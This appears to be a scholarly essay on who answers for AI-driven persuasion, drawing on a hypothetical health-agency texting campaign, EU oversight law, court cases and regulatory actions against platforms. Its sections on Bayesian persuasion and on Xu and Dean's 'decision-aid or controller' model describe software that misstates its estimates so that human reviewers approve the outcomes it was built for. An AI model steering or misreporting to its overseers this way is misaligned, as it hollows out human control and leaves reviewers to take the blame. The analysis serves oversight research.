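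Researchers also disagree about how far from the decision a person can be and still have meaningful control. Kosack and Krüger, in *Human-AI Collaboration in Cognitive Warfare*, design a system that would warn NATO governments of disinformation campaigns. They want people involved partly for security, because an adversary could plant decoys to set off false alarms. In their view, a person has meaningful control only if they can control each step, or at least supervise and intervene. Deciding when and how to use a system is not enough, so the director who sets a cap and reads nothing would not have meaningful control. Annett and Giordano, like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, would allow control through design decisions. This broader definition is the only practical one for a campaign of 100,000 messages, but it requires the director to foresee which limits will matter.

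Yayboke, in *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, wants the United States to go on the offensive. AI agents would map the websites and people that matter in a target country, collect and analyse what they publish, suggest when and where to place messages, and even write them. Yayboke would forbid the use of these tools at home, and would forbid content that encourages or excuses harm to civilians. People would have "multiple points of control" to make sure the operation kept to such standards. (Yayboke is also chief operating officer of the company FilterLabs.AI.)

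Several checkpoints could make accountability more precise than one. An official who approved the sources would answer for their quality, another who approved the audience would answer for the targeting, and a third would answer for the words. But Yayboke describes only one human check in any detail, the checking of sources, and a person can approve every source without seeing a single message. More checkpoints also involve more officials, and each may assume that another will catch the problem. Even well-designed checks need a forum that can question the officials. If the operation hid its origin, the foreign audience would not know whom to question, so a legislature or an inspector at home would have to do the questioning.

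### What the law asks of overseers

The European Union has written human oversight into Article 14 of its AI Act. The article covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A vaccination reminder does not obviously belong among them, but the article is still a useful model of what an overseer needs. The law firms Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal reproduce its list. Overseers must be able to:

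- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The provider has to build a system that people can oversee. The deployer has to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the summary of Article 26 in Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*.

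None of this is legally binding yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

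Article 14 gives powers to the overseer but places the legal duties on companies. A regulator could ask the provider whether the stop button worked, and ask the deployer whether the person in charge of it had any training. The overseer would answer mainly to an employer, for failing to use a power they actually had. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for making providers responsible for overseers' awareness of automation bias, because the bias also depends on the setting in which people work and a duty to enable "awareness" is hard to enforce.

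Reversing an output also helps less with a message than with a rejected loan. The agency can stop sending the frightening text, but it cannot make people forget it. A reviewer who is supposed to prevent harm has to see the message before it goes out.

### When review is meaningful

Data-protection authorities have described in more detail what a reviewer needs, because under their rules a decision with no meaningful human involvement can count as fully automated. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the British regulator, the ICO, expects the reviewer to understand the system's logic and limits, take account of the relevant data, and have the authority to change the result. The reviewer must check every decision before it takes effect, so spot checks are not enough. Helping to design the system does not count as meaningful involvement. The Dutch authority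 also calls for reviewers to have a manageable workload and asks organisations to monitor how often they override the system, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, draws four conditions for effective human oversight from earlier research in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The conditions are a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, real freedom to override, and "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer is actually trying to prevent harm. Reviewers also need enough time, training and expertise.

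Organisations can appear to have a human in charge without giving that person a meaningful role in the decision. *Meaningful human involvement*, a recruitment study by the regulator ICO, describes a manager who received candidates' scores as red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review everyone, but studied the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as automated, although a human clicked the button. The EDPS describes an algorithm that sorted jobseekers in Poland into three groups between 2014 and 2019. Employment advisers could officially override it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

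Staff intentions were the problem in Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which sent people automated demands to repay welfare benefits. According to the EDPS, staff had the power and understanding to reject faulty demands, but managers had set targets for the number issued. The vaccination campaign could create the same problem without anyone noticing. If the agency judged the nurse by how many of her patients booked, she would have a reason to approve the frightening text even when she thought it was wrong for the patient.

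When all the conditions hold, it is fair to ask a reviewer why she let a particular text go to a particular patient. If a condition is missing, whoever failed to provide it has to give part of the answer. For example, if a nurse has ten seconds to review each message and misses a misleading statistic, the manager who set that limit can explain the mistake better than she can.

Time is the hardest condition to meet in mass persuasion. Reading 100,000 texts at a minute each would take one person most of a working year. The EDPS accepts that organisations handling large volumes may have to review a sample, but notes that this check comes after the decision has taken effect and that errors outside the sample may never be found. Even a year of careful reading might not reveal the main problem with the campaign, because each frightening text might be acceptable for the patient who received it.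 A nurse who saw only her own patients would not know that 93% of the public was getting the same one.

### Three layers of oversight

Someone therefore has to look at the whole pattern. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It defines human oversight as deliberate work that an organisation has to assign to particular people, and judges it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The framework divides oversight into at least three layers. The table gives the paper's medical examples and applies each layer to the vaccination campaign.

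| Layer | Medical example | In the vaccination campaign | What the person can answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient | A nurse replaces the frightening text for one patient | Letting a particular message go to a particular person |
| Systemic | A designer notices that a model's performance is drifting and retrains it | An analyst sees one message reaching 93% of people and caps it | The overall pattern, and how long it went uncorrected |
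| Compliance | A compliance officer uses patients' reports to order retraining | An officer compares complaints with the agency's rules and orders a pause | Whether the campaign kept to its legal and contractual limits |

This arrangement suits persuasion better than a single final decision, because many of the harms appear only across many messages. When neighbours compared their texts and drew the wrong conclusion, nobody reviewing single messages could have predicted it. An analyst who tracked complaints and bookings by neighbourhood might have noticed the problem within days. But nobody makes the final decision about the campaign as the nurse does about a text. The agency has to decide beforehand which of the three people can stop the campaign, or each may wait for the others.

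Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so. An analyst whose dashboard shows only total bookings would be in that position, as would a compliance officer who had to ask the campaign's manager for permission to pause it. If the campaign then went wrong, each would be a convenient person to blame, a role that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The EDPS wants investigators in such cases to ask why the procedures did not help the overseer to act in time. They would usually have to ask the people who designed the procedures, because the overseer would not know.

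## The view that the organisation should answer, whether or not it understands the model

An overseer's time, training and power to intervene depend on her employer, so the third view starts with the organisation. It holds that the organisation should answer for a persuasive system's effects because the organisation chose the goal, benefits from the results and can withdraw the system. The health agency decided to maximise bookings, takes credit for 5,900 of them, and could stop the texts at any time. This would be true even if nobody at the agency could explain how the software chose its messages.

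Each of these facts supports a different demand. The agency chose the goal, so the parliamentary committee can ask why it counted bookings and ignored alarm. The agency benefits, so it has a reason to compensate people harmed by the texts, who would otherwise be left worse off by a campaign that helps everyone else. The agency can also withdraw the software, so a penalty may change what it does next, whereas disciplining a nurse would leave the 90/10 rule in place. Sometimes these facts are true of different organisations. If the company that built the software had set the 90/10 split and charged a fee per booking, it would have to answer for the split, and the agency would have to answer for accepting it.

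On this view, ignorance is a poor excuse because the agency can run trials, read samples and collect complaints, which makes it better placed than any recipient to find out what the texts do. If ignorance were a defence, an agency that threw complaints away would be safer from blame than one that read them. Even an agency that tried hard to understand its model and failed would be answerable, because it chose to use the model knowing that it didn't understand it.

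The view also depends on separating accountability from blame. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, credits Helen Nissenbaum with the point that people can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine does without being responsible for it. Some philosophers disagree and hold that only a responsible person can be accountable. On Nissenbaum's view, the agency could owe people a correction even for an effect nobody could have foreseen, though punishing the agency would be harder to defend.

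### Agency laundering

Organisations can avoid answering by pointing to the machine. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call this agency laundering, by analogy with criminals who hide illegal cash among legal takings. They imagine a head of department who wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it. To avoid a row, the head gives the decision to a committee of people who are certain to vote for abolition, and then tells angry colleagues that the committee decided. On their definition, an organisation launders its agency when:

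1. it is morally responsible for some area of activity;
2. it gives a process, a person or another body a causal role in that area;
3. it presents what that process or person does as neutral, relevant or reliable, openly or by implication;
4. this obscures how far the organisation itself caused the outcome;
5. as a result, it fails to account properly for events that it is responsible for.

The last condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. A head who appointed the same committee because they believed in democratic government would have nothing to hide, even if the vote were just as predictable. They would only have to explain their decision to appoint the committee.

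Their main example is Facebook's advertising system. In 2017 journalists at ProPublica, an American news organisation, found that advertisers could target a category of users called "Jew hater", which had more than 2,200 members. The software flagged this audience as too small and suggested adding others, including "Second Amendment". Facebook approved the journalists' advertisement with minor changes. Its algorithms had built the categories from what users typed into their profiles. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, said, "We never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way."

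Rubel and colleagues accept that this was true, but think Facebook needed to explain instead why it had chosen to sell audiences automatically and save the cost of having people check them. They also reject several defences. Users wrote the hateful entries and advertisers chose to target them, but other people's wrongdoing does not excuse Facebook's part. Perhaps no developer meant any harm, but the company's duties do not depend only on its developers' intentions. Facebook's promise to fix the problem also showed that the problem was within its control.

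Under this definition, Rubel and colleagues find laundering in Uber's fare predictions but not in its earnings reminders. The reminders tell drivers how close they are to an earnings target, which may exploit their psychology, but Uber openly says that it sends them to keep drivers working. The app also predicts periods of high fares. Drivers who respond increase the supply of cars, which can make the high fares disappear before the drivers arrive. Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick said that the market set the price, although Uber had designed the system and sent the prompts. The test therefore concerns how an organisation explains itself, and a company that manipulated people openly could pass it.

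The test's first condition is weak because it assumes the responsibility that a company is likely to dispute. Anyone who thinks Facebook owes the public nothing beyond a working advertising market will not accept that it has laundered anything. But the argument exposes a risk in Matthias's position. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether responsibility gaps exist. They point out that a manufacturer that cites one, saying its model was too opaque for anyone to foresee the harm, may be laundering its own decision to sell the product.

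### Moral crumple zones

In a 2019 paper, Elish argued that human operators can also take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, protecting the technical system much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the commentary concentrated on their mistakes, but Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude and then left them to take over in an emergency.

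An operator in a crumple zone may still have done something wrong. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. American accident investigators blamed her inattention, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and poor supervision of its drivers.

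Agency laundering and the moral crumple zone are both reasons not to rely on a single human reviewer. Suppose the agency tells the committee that a qualified nurse approved every text. This is true, but it implies that each text received clinical judgement, and it leaves out that she had ten seconds for each one and that a rule sent one message to 93% of the public. This is agency laundering through a person, which Rubel and colleagues say can work as well as laundering through a machine. If the committee accepts the agency's account, the nurse becomes the moral crumple zone and takes the blame.

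*Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes how ordinary workplaces create this position. Staff who use decision support often keep final responsibility for their decisions but have no say in whether their employer adopts the system. Managers then expect them to decide faster and to check advice they may only partly understand. The paper distinguishes "retail bias", the limited damage that one person's prejudice can do, from "wholesale bias", which a system applies to everyone it processes. The nurse can answer for a retail error, such as a cruel text to a widow, but the 93% is wholesale. The paper recommends working out who is responsible for what, and who has the power to act on it, before the system arrives.

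A reviewer's approval can still have value when it comes with reasons that others can examine. Rubel and colleagues discuss the *Loomis* case, in which a Wisconsin judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required judges to give reasons for the sentence that were independent of the score. A judge might invent those reasons after seeing the score, as Rubel and colleagues acknowledge, but a higher court can at least examine them. The agency could ask its nurse to record a reason for each approval. Each one would then take far more than ten seconds, and the agency would still have to explain the campaign.

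### Liability in court

Courts have readily held organisations responsible for their chatbots. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided one such case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but it linked to a page that said the opposite, and Air Canada refused the claim. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and found Air Canada liable.

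Rivers ruled that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, but Rivers didn't need to know this to find that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the facts were simple, with one false statement, one customer who relied on it and one refused discount.

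In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, named in court papers only as K.G.M. She said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Section 230, a US law of 1996, protects online companies from liability for what other people post, so her lawyers attacked design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July and YouTube said it would too, so the verdict is not final. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury had set a $375 million penalty against Meta for harm to children,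 which Meta also said it would appeal.

The leading American ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversation with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and kept both Character Technologies and Google, which had links to it, in the case. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether they were liable.

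Settlements are a mixed result for accountability because they can compensate plaintiffs without the public explanation that a trial would force. Meta also settled in October 2026, during jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. But more cases are coming. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October and that many of their allegations echo earlier ones against Meta.

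*Moffatt* and the Los Angeles verdict both rest on negligence, so they support a weaker rule than the third view in its purest form. Under that rule, an organisation can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, but not by saying that it didn't understand the model. Strict liability would make an organisation liable even if it had been careful. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, imposes strict liability for defective software. It covers medically recognised psychological harm, but a false belief alone would not qualify.

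### European regulation

A regulator can act before any individual proves a loss. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has, since February 2025, banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if those techniques do all of the following:

- they aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect;
- they do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision;
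- they lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made;
- they cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The words "or have that effect" matter for adaptive systems because a company need not have intended the distortion. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from users' feedback.

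The threshold is still high. If the agency's software learned to text anxious parents late at night, the companion ban might not apply, because anxiety is not on its list unless it amounts to a disability. The main ban might apply if the texts exaggerated the danger tenfold, but a regulator would have to show that a month's missed school, or something worse, was significant harm.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to look for risks in the design of their services and in the way people use them, and to judge how serious those risks are (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining systemic risk*). This duty, in Article 34, explicitly covers the design of recommender systems. Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks. A platform can break these rules even if no one proves that a particular video harmed a particular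 viewer.

The Commission applied both articles to TikTok on 6 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced this "rabbit hole" effect. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reported that officials described the case as their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, and that one said it was "addressing a business model". TikTok had identified some of the risks itself, so it cannot easily claim ignorance.

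On 3 December the Commission made a similar preliminary finding about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) concludes that the risk remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. If the Commission confirms a finding, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The fines so far concern other matters. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports the largest, and *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) covers Temu's promise to examine whether its recommendations spread illegal goods.

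| Company | Subject | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X | Verification badges, advertising archive and researchers' access to data | Fined €120 million in December 2025 |
| Temu | Illegal goods | Fined €200 million; Commission accepted its action plan in October |
| AliExpress | Illegal goods | Fined €550 million in July |
| TikTok | Addictive design, protection of minors and rabbit holes | Preliminary findings in February, July and November |
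| Meta | Addictive design and fraudulent advertisements | Preliminary findings in July and December |

### What an auditor can check

An auditor can learn a good deal from a company's own documents, without understanding its model or having access to it. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examined TikTok's 2025 risk report and found that it gave one set of ratings to "Online Engagement Risks", a broad category that combined repeated exposure with risks as different as dangerous challenges. TikTok rated the risk that remained after its precautions as "Medium". Its main precaution was software that breaks up runs of similar videos, but the report did not say how much repetition the software allows. TikTok supported the rating partly with figures for videos it had removed for breaking its rules. Those figures could not show whether the software worked,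 because the software deals with videos that don't break the rules.

Auditors can also test a system from outside, as ProPublica did when it bought its advertisement. To test a feed, they could open new accounts, spend longer on sad videos in some and on cooking videos in others, and count how many of each account's next 100 recommendations share that theme. If the company claimed to limit repetition, the count would show whether it did for those accounts. But artificial accounts don't behave exactly like people, and the count doesn't measure how the videos affect viewers.

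With access to the agency's records, an auditor could confirm that the frightening message reached 93% of recipients, find out who set the 90/10 split, and check whether a cap took effect on the promised date. If a language model had written the texts, the auditor could read a sample. Suppose a random sample of 300 texts contained no false claims. Statisticians use a rule of thumb, 3 divided by the sample size, to estimate the highest error rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence. Here that is

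3/300 = 1%,

so up to about 1,000 of the 100,000 texts could still contain a false claim. The auditor could report that figure without knowing why the model wrote any of them.

### Free speech

Liability can discourage useful messages as well as harmful ones. If the agency had to compensate every reader it alarmed but gained nothing from the illnesses it prevented, its safest choice would be to send only clinic times. With the invented figures, bookings would then fall from 5,900 to 5,000, even though the frightening text might have been accurate. A platform has an even stronger reason for caution, because it gains almost nothing from carrying any one lawful post, while a lawsuit can cost it millions. If TikTok had to guess how much sadness a court would allow its videos to cause, it might suppress those in which people describe recovering from depression.

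Negligence rules and risk assessments reduce this danger, because a company can protect itself by taking care. The plaintiffs in the American lawsuits try to reduce it further by challenging design instead of content. But design and content are hard to separate, since endless scrolling would probably have done K.G.M. less harm if the videos had been about gardening. Meta and YouTube objected repeatedly during the trial that her lawyers were straying into content.

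American constitutional law also protects some decisions about what to show. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected expression, but it expressly did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave. X's weighted score is close to that kind of feed, although X also uses filters. A company may therefore have less protection when its feed follows users' reactions than when people have decided what the feed should favour.

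A platform that calls its recommendations its own speech gains a constitutional defence, but makes it harder to deny responsibility for them. A federal appeals court used this reasoning against TikTok in 2024, holding that Section 230 did not protect recommendations that were the company's own expression. Another appeals court rejected a similar claim against Meta in 2025. It is also unclear whether a chatbot's words are speech. Judge Conway was not prepared to hold that they were at that stage of *Garcia*. The widow suing OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University disputes the company's free-speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

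### The price of a belief

The tribunal in *Moffatt* could calculate damages easily by comparing two fares. There is no similar way to measure the harm of believing for a month that a disease is ten times deadlier than it is. Courts usually avoid the problem by compensating people for what follows from a belief, such as a lost discount or an illness. The father who kept his daughter at home could perhaps claim for lost wages, but someone who merely worried would have little to claim.

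Private lawsuits are therefore least likely to address small harms to many people. If the campaign caused one euro's worth of needless worry to each of the 93,000 people who got the frightening text, the harm would total €93,000, but no one would sue for a euro. A regulator can act for all of them without pricing each person's worry, since the DSA bases fines on the gravity, duration and recurrence of the breach. But the fine then punishes a failure to assess and reduce a risk, and a company may respond by improving its paperwork more than its feed.

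### A complete record with no one to answer

Heilbrunn (2026) argues that this is already happening in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, a discussion paper from ESCP Business School. The paper distinguishes auditability, meaning that people can reconstruct a decision and check that it followed procedure, from accountability, which requires someone who can justify the decision and answer for its consequences. When a company uses AI in recruitment and rejects a candidate, the data scientist can explain the model, the recruiter can explain how she read its recommendation, and the compliance officer can show that everyone followed the rules. The record is complete, but nobody can account for the rejection as a whole.

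The distinction is sound. The health agency could keep a perfect log of 100,000 texts, with the time and approving nurse for each, and still have no one who could tell the committee why it accepted so much alarm for so few extra bookings. Heilbrunn also claims that accountability shrinks as traceability grows, but without a log the committee might never have learned about the 93%. The paper supports the claim with imagined cases and the philosophy of Günther Anders and Hannah Arendt, and does not compare organisations that keep better and worse records.

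Heilbrunn also looks for an individual who understands and judges the whole decision, while the third view lets the organisation answer as a body. But an organisation can only answer through people, so someone has to face the committee. The agency could name in advance a director who must defend the campaign's overall effects and has the power to stop the campaign. Without that power, the director would be another crumple zone. The DSA moves towards this by requiring a platform's management to approve and regularly review its policies for dealing with systemic risks.

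Even a well-chosen director needs to know what standard the committee will apply. Lechterman argues that holding people accountable can show whether they have kept to agreed standards, but cannot supply the standards. For example, there is no agreed limit on how many sad videos in a row a feed may show. Lechterman adds that demanding an account can still expose gross wrongdoing and help people develop standards. If the TikTok case reaches a final decision, the Commission may have to explain how much repetition it considers too much, and other platforms could then check their feeds against its answer.

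## Can advising and acting be told apart in persuasion?

The rule that a human must make the final decision works only if people can tell when a system is advising and when it is acting. The distinction seems clear in lending, where a system produces a credit score and a bank decides whether to make the loan. It is harder to draw in persuasion. An adviser who controls the information can largely determine what someone decides, even if that person is free to refuse the advice. A message can also change someone's mind as soon as they read it, which leaves no later step at which a human could make the final decision.

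### Steering a decider who is free to refuse

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full result honestly.

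With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because any given defendant is probably innocent. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30%. The prosecutor does best with one that is deliberately imprecise. It points to guilt for every guilty defendant, but also for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. When it points to guilt, the probability that the defendant is guilty is

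(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%,

which is just enough for the judge to convict. For every 100 defendants, the results are:

| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Best for the prosecutor | 60 | 30 | 70 |

An honest investigation can produce at most 60 convictions, because only 30 defendants are guilty and the judge will convict a group only if at least half of it is guilty.

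The judge reasons correctly. She knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, and she can acquit whenever she likes. But she convicts twice as many people as she would if she knew who was guilty, and her verdicts are correct no more often than if she had ignored the investigation.

The same could happen to the nurse who approves the health agency's texts. Suppose the frightening text suits 30% of patients, and she approves it whenever it is at least 50% likely to suit the patient. A supplier paid per booking could tell her nothing false and still design screening questions that lead her to approve it for 60%, half of whom it doesn't suit.

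A stricter standard would help. If the judge required a 90% probability of guilt, the same arithmetic would limit convictions to 0.3/0.9, or about 33 in 100, and only about three of those convicted would be innocent. Ordering her own tests could also help. The power to refuse does little for the defendants unless the judge has a high standard of proof or her own access to the evidence.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor investigates, but few reviewers know that much about their software. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) uses a looser version of the game to study language models. The model playing the judge is told that the prosecutor may reveal only part of the evidence, but that everything revealed is true. This is closer to advertising, where a company can pick the most favourable facts after seeing all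 of them.

### When recommendations alone can control a decision

In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) work out how far software could control decisions if it could only make recommendations. Their software has a target decision and has learned how a particular person responds to its advice. One of their examples is a loan manager who underrates high chances of repayment. If the software reports that an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, he acts as if the chance were 67%. If it reports 94%, he acts as if the chance were 80%, the result its designer wanted.

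They prove that the software can fully control a decision if, and only if, some recommendation would lead the person to make it. If the manager never treated a certain kind of applicant as having more than a 70% chance of repaying, no recommendation could move him to 80%. Similarly, if a nurse refused to send the frightening text to anyone recently bereaved, the software could not control her decisions in those cases. It might still control her in all the others, though her occasional refusals would make her look independent.

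The software may be able to learn how people respond without experimenting on them. Under fairly general assumptions, it can work this out from past decisions, even if all its recommendations at the time were truthful. In the loan example, records of applicants who looked the same to the manager but had different scores would help.

A manager who learns that the software reports 94% when its estimate is 80% can convert the figure back and make the decision he prefers. The software then does better by being vague. Xu and Dean show that, when the software's objective differs from the person's, the software reports only a range, such as 60% to 80%, and the person chooses whatever seems best for that range. The further apart the objectives are, the less the recommendations can convey. If they are far enough apart, the recommendations convey nothing, and the manager decides as he would have done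 alone.

This is more reassuring than the prosecutor's example, in which the judge knows about the bias and is still swayed by it. Xu and Dean's software can recommend anything, so a suspicious person discounts its recommendations. The prosecutor, however, has to report the result of a real investigation, which the judge would be wrong to dismiss. Suspicion therefore protects a reviewer against exaggeration, but not against honest results from a test designed to favour one answer.

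Xu and Dean present their results as the limits of what is possible and do not show that any deployed system steers its users in this way. They assume that the software has perfect information about the right outcome and that the person has no information the software lacks. This excludes cases such as a nurse who has heard about a patient's bereavement when the software has no record of it. They also cite studies in which decision aids built for accuracy had little effect on doctors' and judges' final decisions.

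Even so, their model shows why a record of human approvals is weak evidence of human control. The record would look the same whether the loan manager had judged each case himself or the software had adjusted its figures to produce the results it was built to produce. An auditor could tell the difference by comparing the software's internal estimate of each applicant with the figure it displayed. Xu and Dean warn of "accountability laundering", in which the manager answers for decisions while the software's designer gets the outcomes it wanted.

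### Approving an advertisement but not its audience

Online advertising splits one persuasive act between two organisations. On Meta's platforms, the advertiser writes the advertisement and sets its objective, budget and eligible audience. Each time someone in that audience could see an advertisement, Meta holds an auction. According to *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025), the winner depends on the advertisers' bids and on Meta's prediction of how relevant each advertisement is to that person.

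Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, measured the effect by spending about $13,700 on political ads on Facebook, with the same targeting and budgets for both parties. Among registered voters, over 65% of those who saw the Democratic ads were Democrats, compared with under 40% for the Republican ads. The audience for a neutral political ad was 47% Democratic.

Advertisers also paid more to reach users with opposing political views. Showing conservatives an advertisement for Bernie Sanders cost $15.39 per thousand views, about 40% more than the $10.98 for one supporting Donald Trump. In another test, users saw identical neutral advertisements, but some appeared to Facebook's software to link to a candidate's website. The audiences still differed, so Facebook must have made at least part of its choice of audience before users reacted.

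The study covered only the researchers' own advertisements, and the skew did not appear when they targeted people who had donated to political campaigns. But the researchers controlled the other conditions, so the study is good evidence that the delivery system caused the skew. They also warned that a campaign might not notice the skew in Facebook's reports.

In *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 110,000 campaign advertisements that ran on Facebook and Instagram before the 2024 European Parliament elections, concentrating on those that did not target either sex. After they adjusted for content, age targeting, country and other factors, the gap between men's and women's shares of the audience was 6.2 percentage points wider for populist parties than for other parties, or about three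 more men in every 100 viewers. Populist parties in Europe already attract more men, and Meta's software may have learned and amplified this pattern. However, Bär and colleagues did not run the advertisements themselves, so differences they could not measure may explain part of the gap.

An advertiser who wants a balanced audience may have to accept fewer responses. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which examined a live campaign to promote resources for small business owners, lists three main causes of skewed delivery: the platform's predictions of relevance, competition from other advertisers for certain groups, and differences in how often groups usually engage. Because of the third cause, balancing the audience can reduce responses even if the platform's predictions are perfect. The health agency faced the same trade-off when it considered a cap on its frightening message.

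Meta is clearly acting when it chooses the audience, even though the advertiser has approved the advertisement. The advertiser is answerable for the words it approved and the targeting it chose, but Meta shares responsibility for who saw the advertisement.

### Posting what a system wrote

In some political campaigns, the human both approves the message and publishes it. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) calls this "cyborg propaganda". An organiser, or software that monitors public debate, issues an instruction such as "oppose the tax bill". A language model turns it into thousands of different posts, each in the style of a particular supporter. The supporters receive the posts in an app and publish them from their own accounts. The software then measures the response and uses it to adapt the next instruction.

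Kunst and colleagues draw on promotional material, leaked documents and journalism. Their closest real example is LogiVote, a commercial platform that writes a unique comment for each user to post. Investigative reporting found that it had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Kunst and colleagues do not measure how many users edit the comments or whether readers change their minds. They say their case for regulation does not depend on proof that any campaign persuaded anyone.

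They consider two ways of seeing the people who post. On one view, a supporter who taps "post" without thinking is a "cognitive proxy" who lends an identity to someone else's message. On the other, supporters pool their influence much as workers do in a union, and the software helps people who have opinions but struggle to express them. Kunst and colleagues think that the second view would be credible only if:

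- groups with little money could use the system on roughly the same terms as rich ones;
- participants could see who was behind the instruction, who paid for it and why;
- participants could substantially change what the system wrote;
- the organiser were identifiable and had to make the same disclosures as other political spenders.

They argue that the commercial platforms fail all four conditions. That seems too strong for the third condition, since users can generally edit a text before posting it, though the platforms have little reason to encourage editing.

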